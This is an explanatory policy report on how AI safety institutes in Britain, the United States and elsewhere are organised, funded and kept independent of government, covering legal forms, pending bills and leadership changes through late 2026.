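# Designing an AI safety institute that can grow with demand and stay independent of its government

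## What an AI safety institute does and why scale and independence conflict

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises government about them, usually without powers to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments, including Canada's and Australia's, have followed. The names keep changing. Britain's institute is now the AI Security Institute (the UK institute), and the American one is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (the US centre). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

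An AI safety institute has to grow because new models arrive quickly and can do more each time. It also has to control its own findings, because a safety finding that a minister can soften is of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust a model. These needs conflict because most of what the institute needs in order to grow comes from the government whose influence it has to resist.

### Origins at Bletchley Park

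The AI safety institute is a British design. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as a first wave of technical bodies inside government that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and could not regulate. The survey's details of hosts and budgets are out of date, but it remains a good account of why governments built the institutes this way.

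Governments at the summit signed the Bletchley Declaration, which defined what the new bodies would study. It placed the gravest risks at the "frontier" of AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also covered narrower systems with comparably dangerous abilities. The threshold for a frontier model rises with every new leading model, so an institute that watches the frontier has no fixed list of models to work through.

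An international network followed, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024 with ten countries and the European Union taking part (Variengien and Martinet, *AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Its members first met in San Francisco that November. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name without the word "safety". The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which took part in 2024, are not on the list, and neither is India.

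### What the institutes do

An AI safety institute mainly tests AI systems. In a test, called an evaluation, the system is given tasks that show what it can do and how it behaves. For example, testers might give a model a simulated company network and see how far it can break in, to find out whether it could help a hacker.

Under the network's guidance, which the AI Security Institute summarises, evaluators decide what question the test has to answer and choose tasks that help answer it. They adjust prompts, tools and settings to get the best performance they can from the model, because a poor set-up can hide a dangerous ability. This step is called elicitation. They keep settings and scoring rules consistent so that they can compare results between models. They also keep logs and check them for faults in the test itself. An evaluation done before the developer releases the model is called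 a pre-deployment evaluation.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, warned that tests might not reveal the full extent of a model's abilities and said the institute would not declare any system "safe". It presented evaluations as an early warning for government and companies.

Besides testing, institutes have three functions, which Araujo and colleagues call research, standards and cooperation. Research includes developing better tests and other work, such as the UK institute's on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Not every institute does research. Japan's announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would draw on results from abroad. For standards, most institutes write guidance that others may adopt, such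 as the American institute's 2024 draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. Cooperation covers dealings with companies, academics and other governments. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), for example, the two countries' institutes will share findings on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

### How an institute differs from a regulator

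An AI safety institute tests what a company lets it test and reports what it finds. A regulator, by contrast, can demand documents, fine a company or keep a product off the market. According to its founding paper, the UK institute "is not a regulator" and has no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

Araujo and colleagues see two advantages in an institute without hard powers. Such powers bring procedures to guarantee fairness and transparency, which would slow a small body of experts in a fast-moving field. They also pull that body into the politics of an economically important industry. Without them, however, an institute depends on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this.

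In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Office does an institute's work through a dedicated safety unit, but its main job is to enforce the EU's AI Act. Variengien and Martinet note that it can request information from developers and impose sanctions. Japan may be moving in the same direction, though the new powers might not go to its institute. Its current AI law lets the state only investigate, guide and advise. On November 11, 2026, a government working group presented a draft that would require developers of the most capable systems to take safety measures, enforced through orders with penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Later that month, Nippon.com ran the headline *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

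Hosts and legal forms vary more than powers do. They also change often, so the last column of the table dates each row.

| Body | Host | Legal form | Powers over developers | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office (moved in 2026) | Unit of a department | None | November 2026 |
| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce | Unit of a federal agency | None; voluntary agreements | November 2026 |
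| EU AI Office | European Commission | Office within the Commission | Can request information and impose sanctions | July 2024 |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the industry ministry | Unit of a public agency | None | October 2024 |
| Canada | Federal innovation department | Unit of a department | None | Founding, 2024; still active October 2026 |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Part of a state-funded research institute | None | Founding, 2024 |
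| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | University centre that the government designated | None | Designation, 2024 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Hub linking universities and research bodies | None | Founding, 2025 |
| France | Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Grouping of existing bodies | None | Founding, 2025 |
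| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Unit of a department | None | Announcement, 2025 |

The British row comes from the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In July 2026, those changes broke up the department that had previously hosted the institute and supplied its money and orders. The American row follows NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The US centre had no statutory basis in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill that month to write it into law.

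### What has to scale

Scalability here means the ability to handle more models, tests and kinds of risk without a matching rise in delay, cost or error. An institute can scale well in one of these respects but not in another.

The number of models is the easiest to see. NIST's list of the US centre's work includes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and an assessment of GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released on June 16. Z.ai released its successor, GLM-5.3, less than two months later, on August 14. These examples cover only two companies in one country, and only models whose weights anyone can download.

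In-depth tests take more labour than large numbers of simple ones. A tester can ask a chatbot a few thousand questions with little effort, but testing an agent, a system that takes actions through software over many steps, requires building a realistic environment for it to act in. In a post for the network, Singapore's institute says such tests also need representative data, measures of both the result and how the system reached it, and a mixture of rules, language models and people to do the scoring.

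The range of risks has widened too. In 2023 the UK institute planned to cover harm to society, weak safeguards, loss of human control, and dangerous uses such as cyberattacks and weapons. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since added other research areas, including whether systems behave as their makers intend and whether they can do AI research on their own. Each new area needs its own specialists, because a biologist can't do the work of an expert on cyberattacks.

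An institute also has to work quickly, because a pre-deployment evaluation loses most of its value if the results arrive after launch. France's institute, INESIA, has published advice for evaluators short of time and computing power. It suggests that they settle which decision the result will inform, start with light tests, and go deeper only where those tests find something. This is sensible, but it saves time by not looking deeper into anything the light tests miss. An institute that claims to keep pace with frontier AI should specify in which respect, such as speed or depth.

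### Independence from whom, and in what

The word "independent" is just as vague. An institute may need freedom from ministers, its host department, the AI industry or foreign governments. It may need that freedom in its agenda (what it studies), its methods, its findings or its decisions to publish. It can have some of these freedoms without the others. For example, if a minister sets the agenda by telling an institute to study cyberattacks, the study may still be honest, but rewriting its conclusion would ruin it, whoever chose the topic.

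The US centre's agenda includes political aims. NIST has asked it to test models for threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The second task is trade diplomacy, and it gives the centre a stake in how American products look abroad, though it does not prove that anyone has distorted a test result.

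When the UK government founded its institute, it was mainly concerned with independence from companies. The founding paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", since at the time developers ran most tests of advanced models themselves and nobody outside could verify the results. Araujo and colleagues likewise argue that sitting inside government may have protected the first institutes from capture better than an industry-led arrangement would have. Capture happens when a public body comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to examine. They add that closeness to industry remains a problem. This complicates any plan to move an institute further from ministers, because a body outside government still needs money and access to models, both of which the companies have.

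Foreign governments can also interfere. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, in September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days.

This report distinguishes formal from actual independence, because a body can have either without the other. A body is formally independent if a law, charter or contract protects it from government direction. It is actually independent to the extent that it chooses its work and states its findings without such direction.

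An independent institute must still be accountable, because it spends public money and can get things wrong. Legislators can question a finding after publication, and auditors can examine the accounts, without changing what the institute found. An official who changes a finding before publication is directing the institute. Accountability can also favour openness, as when members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the US centre had stopped publishing its safety reports.

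### Why growth pulls an institute towards government

Funding is the clearest link between an institute's size and its government. An institute inside a department grows when ministers or legislators give it more money and shrinks when they don't. Britain's AI Security Institute also gets computing power from the government, through priority access to a state supercomputing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

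Legal powers would end an institute's dependence on the goodwill of companies, but only a legislature can grant those powers. In Britain, that normally requires a government willing to give the bill parliamentary time. The same law could also give ministers control over the institute.

Dependence on secret information is harder to avoid. The UK founding paper said that only governments can run evaluations bearing on national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Someone testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon has to know which details matter, and much of that knowledge is classified. An outside laboratory with cleared staff could do some of this work, but the state would still decide who gets clearance and what the laboratory may disclose. An institute that takes on the gravest risks therefore has to follow the secrecy rules of the agencies that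 hold the knowledge.

Access to companies' unreleased models is only partly an exception. Developers grant it under voluntary agreements, but Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of government gave the institutes more leverage, because a company that refuses their request risks stricter rules later. A charity making the same request does not have that leverage.

There is a serious case for this closeness, because an institute exists to inform decisions and decision-makers listen more readily to people who work near them. The UK institute describes itself as working "in the heart of the UK government" and lists the backing of the Prime Minister's office among its resources. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the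 AI Security Institute* (2026). On November 29 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published the letter the next day, a level of attention that few research bodies at a distance from government receive.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

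The British experience fits the hopeful view, but it is a single case, and ministers may have funded the institute well because they already cared about the subject and would have done so however close it was to government. In the United States, the new arrangement was too recent in November 2026 to have produced any money. The American case does show that staying small is not enough to protect an institute. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and this did not stop the White House from intervening.

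## Legal form and how easily a government can undo it

An institute's legal form determines who can rename it, change its task or close it, and how long that takes. The British and American institutes are both units inside a department, the legal form that is easiest for a government to undo. Since the start of 2025, their governments have made three changes of name and one change of host between the two institutes.

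Every other form puts some obstacle between a minister and the institute. The table lists the main forms in rough order of distance from ministers.

| Form | Who can close it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in a department | A minister | An instruction |
| Executive agency | A minister | An announcement, then a transfer of staff and work |
| Statutory body | The legislature, or a minister if the law allows it | A new act, or regulations under the existing one |
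| Contractor-run laboratory | The department that pays for it | Ending the contract or letting it run out |
| Government-funded charity | Its trustees or members | Winding it up (government can only withdraw its money) |
| Office of the legislature | The legislature | Repealing its law, or voting it no money |

### The British institute, a unit inside a department

A unit like the UK institute is legally part of its department, which employs the staff, signs the contracts and answers for the unit in Parliament. The unit cannot borrow, and it has no duties of its own that a court could enforce.

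The main advantage of this form is speed. Britain went from announcing a taskforce to opening an institute in about seven months. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder with its own act of Parliament, was promised in the March 2020 Budget and started in January 2023, almost three years later. Secret work is also easier in a unit, because civil servants can get security clearance and already use government networks.

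Changing a unit is just as quick. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. Parliament did not vote on any of this and did not need to. How much changed is open to argument. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. But the founding paper had listed harm to society among the institute's subjects, and the government needed only a press release to narrow that list.

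Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on July 20, 2026, and the next day he dissolved the institute's host, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The changes took effect immediately "where possible", according to *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. They came so fast that nobody had yet said where the Government Digital Service would go, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) noted that day. The UK government settled this on July 22 in a published list of changes, which also included moving the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments.

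British ministers move statutory functions between departments by an order under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975. The institute has no statutory functions, so there was little to transfer except people, contracts and equipment. The move to the Cabinet Office may well have helped the institute by bringing it closer to the Prime Minister. But the institute, which looks for faults in AI, now shares a department with an AI Taskforce whose job is to drive the government's AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth". The Cabinet Office now also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service.

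Reorganisations also take time and money. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that creating a medium-sized department, whether new or merged, costs about £15 million up front and much more in lost productivity. An earlier business department took two years to work normally. The institute moved as a single unit, so it probably lost less than that.

In November 2024 Kyle had proposed a more secure legal form for the institute. He said a coming AI bill would make it an arm's-length body, which government funds but does not run day to day, and would make developers' voluntary commitments on testing binding. The government kept postponing the bill, and in November 2026 the institute still had no statute. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill in March 2025, but it would have created a separate AI Authority and left the institute's legal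 position unchanged.

### The American centre's three names

The US centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had for too long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

The centre was given new tasks after it was renamed. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it: the spread of AI through the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Testing is not on the list, though it serves several of these aims. However, the centre's current NIST web page describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research.

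The centre was renamed a second time in the autumn of 2026. On September 29 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers federal agencies' official documents and communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the centre's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The timing suggests that the order prompted the change, though it does not explain why "innovation" now comes before "standards" in the name.

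The centre's name could be dropped entirely because it was not set in statute. An act of Congress would have made that harder. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that applied the new term to emails, speeches, websites and job titles but left legal language unchanged. Trump had met the same limit in September 2025, when he ordered officials to call the Department of Defense the Department of War. He could make that only a secondary title because the department's legal name is in statute.

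Control of the centre shifted too. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the report, the administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. NIST remained the legal host throughout, so the organisation chart is a poor guide to who controls a unit without a statute.

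### Executive agencies

In Britain, an executive agency is legally part of its department, but it has its own chief executive and accounts. A published framework document sets out which decisions ministers take and which they leave to the agency. Staff can point to this document when a minister interferes, but ministers can rewrite it.

A trading fund suits work that needs expensive equipment. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, became one in 1996, which let it charge customers, keep the income and borrow within limits. An AI safety institute could likewise charge developers for tests, though it would then depend on them for part of its income.

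Closing an agency takes longer than closing a unit, but a government can still do it in little more than a year. In August 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the health secretary announced the end of Public Health England, an executive agency with thousands of staff. The government had closed it by October 2021 and did not need an act of Parliament to do so.

An agency is also easy to create. Burnham's reorganisation included a OneGov Delivery Agency, which is to manage recruitment, pensions, security vetting and the Government Car Service "at arm's length". These services are therefore to have more distance from ministers than the body that tests AI.

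### Statutory bodies

A statutory body is created by an act, and normally only another act can end it. ARIA's act, passed in February 2022, is unusual because it lets a minister dissolve the agency by regulations, after consultation and with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, but not until ten years after the act passed. So in July 2026 Burnham could give ARIA a new sponsoring department, but he could not dissolve it without a new act.

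Parliament can repeal the ten-year bar at any time, as it can any act, but a hostile minister would have to work in public, through a bill, debates and votes, which takes time. In August 2010, ministers announced that they would abolish the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English councils. They needed an act to do it, and the commission did not close until March 2015. Parliament can also weaken this protection for many bodies at once, as it did with the Public Bodies Act 2011, which let ministers abolish or merge listed statutory bodies by order.

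ARIA's act lets ministers give the agency directions in the interests of national security. This power may seldom affect ARIA, which funds speculative research, but it could cover most of the work of an institute that studies cyberattacks and biological weapons. A British statute for the UK institute would need a narrower version, perhaps one that let ministers protect secrets but not choose tests or alter results.

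A statutory body is usually a legal person, so it can sign contracts, own computers and employ people in its own name, though it generally still needs ministers' consent to borrow. Parliament also exempted ARIA from public procurement rules, which would help an institute that has to buy computing power quickly. It also exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, which is less helpful for public trust.

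NIST is the nearest American comparison, since it has a statute but sits inside a department. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and had to pass another act, in 1988, to give it its present name and a larger role in helping industry. NIST's statutory protection does not extend to the units inside it, which is how it came to host a unit with no legal basis of its own.

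South Korea's AI safety institute has some basis in statute. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate such an institute but does not require it, so the minister may also stop operating it.

Even a firm statute may not protect an agency if the government is willing to test the law. Congress gave the US Agency for International Development a statutory basis in 1998. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of the agency's programmes and by July had moved the rest into the State Department, although Congress had not passed a law abolishing the agency.

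### The bill to put the American centre into law

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, set out to "codify" the existing US centre, which means writing it into law. MeriTalk reported that the aim was to make the centre's work on evaluations and standards permanent. On June 18, 2026, he introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 9363, with co-sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, though Roll Call noted that members put off the arguments about money and staff numbers.

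The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a complete replacement text dated three days before the vote, would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. That would be the body's fourth name, though the text's entry for the table of contents still uses "Center for AI Standards and Innovation."

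If an act set the centre's name and location, an executive order could no longer change either. The Secretary could study whether the centre should become a separate agency of the Commerce Department and would then make recommendations to Congress, but the text gives the Secretary no power to carry them out alone.

NIST currently gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations. The bill would also let it make voluntary agreements with developers for classified ones. Its director would have a seat in any AI policy process the White House convenes, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would be a more regular route to the President's staff than the informal reporting ABC News described.

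The bill would do much less to stop a Secretary from redirecting the centre. The centre's activities would range from measuring the risks of AI systems to supporting American leadership in developing them. A Secretary could assign nearly all the staff to supporting American leadership and only a handful to measuring risks, and a court could probably do little about it. The bill also gives the director no fixed term.

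The bill has not moved since the committee vote, the last action listed on the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*. If the House and Senate do not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and its supporters have to start again.

Some larger bills would also codify the centre, but they may be harder to pass. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). FedScoop reported that it would formally establish the centre in the Commerce Department, but it would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive describes a House bill, by the same two members and several colleagues, that would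 codify the centre and have it certify outside auditors of AI companies.

The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, was still waiting for its committee session in late August, when one congressman wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A Senate bill would create the centre along with a consortium and a programme of testbeds, and would require audits by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog (congress.wiki, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). Many legislators want the centre to have a statute, but their bills do very different things.

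### Contractor-run laboratories

In a contractor-run laboratory, government pays for the work and often owns the buildings, while an outside organisation employs and manages the staff. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards, has been run this way and under several other arrangements. It began in 1900 under the supervision of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and passed to a government department in 1918. It became an executive agency in 1990, and in 1995 the government handed its operation to Serco, an outsourcing company.

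In 2012 ministers announced that they would let Serco's contract end because they wanted closer ties with universities. The government took over NPL's operating company in January 2015, with the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey as partners. NPL's measurement work continued throughout. Its history suggests that a technical body can survive several changes of legal form if industry needs its work every day. The history is less encouraging about independence, because the government chose each of the last three changes and could make them without an act of Parliament.

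The United States has about forty federally funded research and development centres. Universities, non-profit organisations and companies run them for a sponsoring agency. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, is one. Federal procurement rules require the operator to work objectively and independently in the public interest and to be free of conflicts of interest. In return, the sponsor gives it access that ordinary contractors do not get, including to sensitive government data and other companies' proprietary information. Such a centre may not compete with private firms for federal work. Its agreement lasts up to five years, and before renewing it the sponsor must review whether the centre is still needed.

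This would suit an AI safety institute rather well. The institute needs classified knowledge about weapons from the government and unreleased models from AI companies, and the rules for these centres provide for both. The operator can hire outside the civil service, and the sponsor can add work by amending a contract. In defence, at least, Congress limits growth by capping the staff-years that the Department of Defense may buy from its centres each year.

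The weakness is that the agreement has to be renewed. A sponsor can let it expire without legislation, although closing a large laboratory would start a political fight with the state that hosts it. Changing the operator is much more common. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006, when a consortium took over, and another consortium followed in 2018. A sponsor that can take away a contract that large has influence over the operator even if it never issues an improper order. Long agreements and published renewal criteria would reduce that influence but not remove it.

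### Government-funded charities

Charities are even more independent of ministers, at least on paper. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity that five universities and a public research council set up in 2015. Its trustees govern it, and charity law requires them to pursue its charitable purposes even if a minister wants something else.

In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute's chair. He wanted defence and national security at the core of its work, led by people with a background in those fields, and warned that the government might otherwise review its long-term funding. In August a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, the regulator, and warned that the institute could collapse if it lost that funding. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her resignation in early September. By then the institute had promised to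 do more on defence.

Kyle had no power to give the Turing an order, but a letter about its funding had much the same effect. He had a case, since critics had complained for years that the institute lacked focus and had been slow to respond to large language models, and a minister who spends public money on research may reasonably ask what it is for.

A charity can borrow, sign contracts, take donations and hire on its own terms, so it can grow without the finance ministry's permission if it finds money outside government. For an AI safety institute, the obvious source is the AI industry. Secret work would still need government clearance.

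### Offices of the legislature

Ministers have no authority over an office that belongs to the legislature. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. The office answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. It produced about 750 reports over 23 years.

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, including congressional staff. Amo Houghton, a Republican who admired the Office of Technology Assessment, won a House vote to keep it going. But the final budget gave it only enough money to shut down, and it closed on September 29, 1995, less than nine months after the new Congress met.

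Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still exists in law but has no staff or money. House appropriators tried to revive it in 2019 and failed. A statute can stop a minister from closing an institute, but it cannot make a legislature fund one. An office that serves only Congress has no other funder to turn to when Congress loses interest.

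Such an office would also struggle to grow. The Office of Technology Assessment had only about 140 permanent staff shortly before it closed, and Congress funded it from the same budget that pays for legislators' own aides. An AI office would also depend on the executive branch for classified information, and developers might hesitate to give an unreleased model to an office that serves 535 members of Congress.

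### How long agencies survive

Individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument, so it helps to look at counts as well. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman traced 175 American federal agencies from 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973. He compared only those two dates, so he missed any agency created and abolished in between. This weakens the conclusion many readers drew, that government agencies almost never die.

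David Lewis, another American political scientist, used a better design. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, to list agencies that the federal government had created between 1946 and 1997, and he recorded which of them had ended. He reported in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62 percent had ended. He also estimated each agency's chance of ending in a given year if it had survived until then. That chance rose when political opponents of the agency's founders came to power.

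In a follow-up article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management in the United States* (2004), Lewis found that agencies insulated from the president lasted longer. Insulation meant features such as a place outside the main departments, a board or commission at the top, and fixed terms for leaders. Lewis also saw a drawback, because each new president inherits a growing collection of agencies that are hard to manage.

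*Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), by William Howell and Lewis, compared 425 agencies and found that those created by executive action were significantly less insulated than those created by legislation. The US centre fits this pattern. An agency's age also affects its risk of closure, and the institutes founded in 2023 are still young. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), by Daniel Carpenter and Lewis, found that this risk first rises, as politicians learn what the agency is like, and only later falls.

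Lewis's result is good evidence that insulated agencies tend to survive longer, but weaker evidence that insulation is the cause. Legislators build strong protections for agencies they care about, and an agency with powerful friends might last without a board or fixed terms. The data also end in 1997, and a directory of agencies may leave out small units inside larger bodies, like the US centre. Survival is also hard to define. The US centre has survived since 2023 if one follows its staff and its place in NIST, but one could also say that the original institute ended in June 2025, when its name and tasks changed. A government that can change a body's purpose has less need to close it, and a count of closures doesn't include such changes.

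### Whether a statute locks in an outdated mandate

The usual objection to a statute is that AI changes faster than legislatures can amend laws. A law passed in early 2023 might have required an institute to test chatbots, but by 2026 its most urgent work would have been on agents that can break into company networks. A unit in a government department can adapt within weeks. The UK institute started working on criminal misuse, and later on AI systems that do AI research, without asking Parliament.

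This is a good argument against detailed mandates but a weak one against broad ones. NIST's mandate is so broad that the agency could open an AI safety institute in 2023 without a new law. Drafters can also let officials update the parts that change quickly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and it lets the European Commission change that threshold without new legislation.

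H.R. 9363 works in a similar way. Officials would have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems the centre covers, and they would update it as the director saw fit. The list of duties ends with a catch-all that allows any other action the director considers necessary for the centre's activities.

But flexible wording also helps a government that wants the institute to do less. The bill requires the centre to settle its definition in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. An administration that wanted fewer tests could press for a narrower definition without amending the act. A safer act would state the core duty itself, such as testing the most capable models and reporting on them, and let officials set only the technical threshold.

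Review clauses are another way to keep a mandate current. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs the surveillance of communications, required the Home Secretary to report on how it was working after about five and a half years. The report appeared in February 2023, and Parliament amended the act in April 2024. The clause worked, but the update came more than seven years after the original law. Two years between reviews would be more sensible for AI. The House bill already contains part of such a clause, since it would require the Commerce Secretary to report to two congressional committees every year on the centre's goals, priorities and gaps in expertise.

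But under the bill's sunset clause, the whole section on the centre would expire five years after enactment, which fits badly with the aim of making the centre's work permanent. The centre could stay open after that, because it exists today without a statute, but it would again depend on the Commerce Secretary's goodwill.

Congress does miss such deadlines. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had support in both parties, but it still lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a budget fight, and Congress temporarily revived it in November. If legislators do nothing, a sunset clause ends the institute's legal protection, while a review leaves that protection in place with a somewhat dated mandate, which is much easier to fix.

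## Appointing, dismissing and directing the leadership

A government that cannot close an institute can still change who runs it. It may be able to choose the head, set the length of their term, decide the grounds for dismissal and whom the head answers to, and give orders about particular tests.

A minister who appoints a sympathetic head may not need other means of control, such as improper orders. Near the end of a term, a head who wants reappointment has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single long term avoids this, but only if the law also limits removal. An official who serves "at will" can lose the job at any time, for any reason. Removal "for cause" requires a reason listed in law, and American statutes usually list inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance in office.

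Reporting lines are harder to judge, because "reporting" to someone can mean sending them results or taking orders from them. Orders about a single test are the hardest to see from outside, because when a minister gets a test dropped or asks for easier tasks, no post falls vacant and nothing is announced.

The table compares the two AI institutes with four older bodies that also produce findings governments may dislike.

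| Post | Who appoints | Term | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director, US centre | Commerce Department | None fixed | None needed |
| Director, UK institute | Host department, under civil service rules | None in statute | Civil service employment rules |
| US Commissioner of Labor Statistics | President, with Senate consent | Four years | None needed |
| Member, US National Transportation Safety Board | President, with Senate consent | Five years | The usual three causes, now in legal doubt |
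| Chair, UK Office for Budget Responsibility | Chancellor, with the consent of a Commons committee | Five years | Listed grounds, with the committee's consent |
| US Comptroller General, the head of Congress's watchdog | President, after a congressional commission recommends names, with Senate consent | 15 years | Listed grounds, and only by Congress |

### The US centre's leadership in 2026

The US centre had three heads between April and July 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, says the White House stepped in to remove him after four days, and that people attributed this partly to its dislike of Anthropic.

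The Commerce Department gave a milder account. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an unnamed official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. In this version, Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. Both accounts agree that the department chose Burns and then replaced him within days, but the claims about the White House's role and motive come from unnamed sources. The suspected motive is at least plausible, because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the supply chain.

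Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was a government insider. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and, as Bennet (2026) notes in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, was advising the deputy commerce secretary before taking over the centre. He resigned after three months. The department confirmed this on July 20, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and an unnamed official said the appointment had always been temporary. In April, however, the department's spokesman had described Fall to Mitchell as "the next Director", without calling the appointment temporary.

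The department gave CyberScoop no details of why Fall left. In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, citing press reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall and asking for the specific justification (Khanna, 2026). Fall's resignation is therefore on the record, but the claim that it was forced is not.

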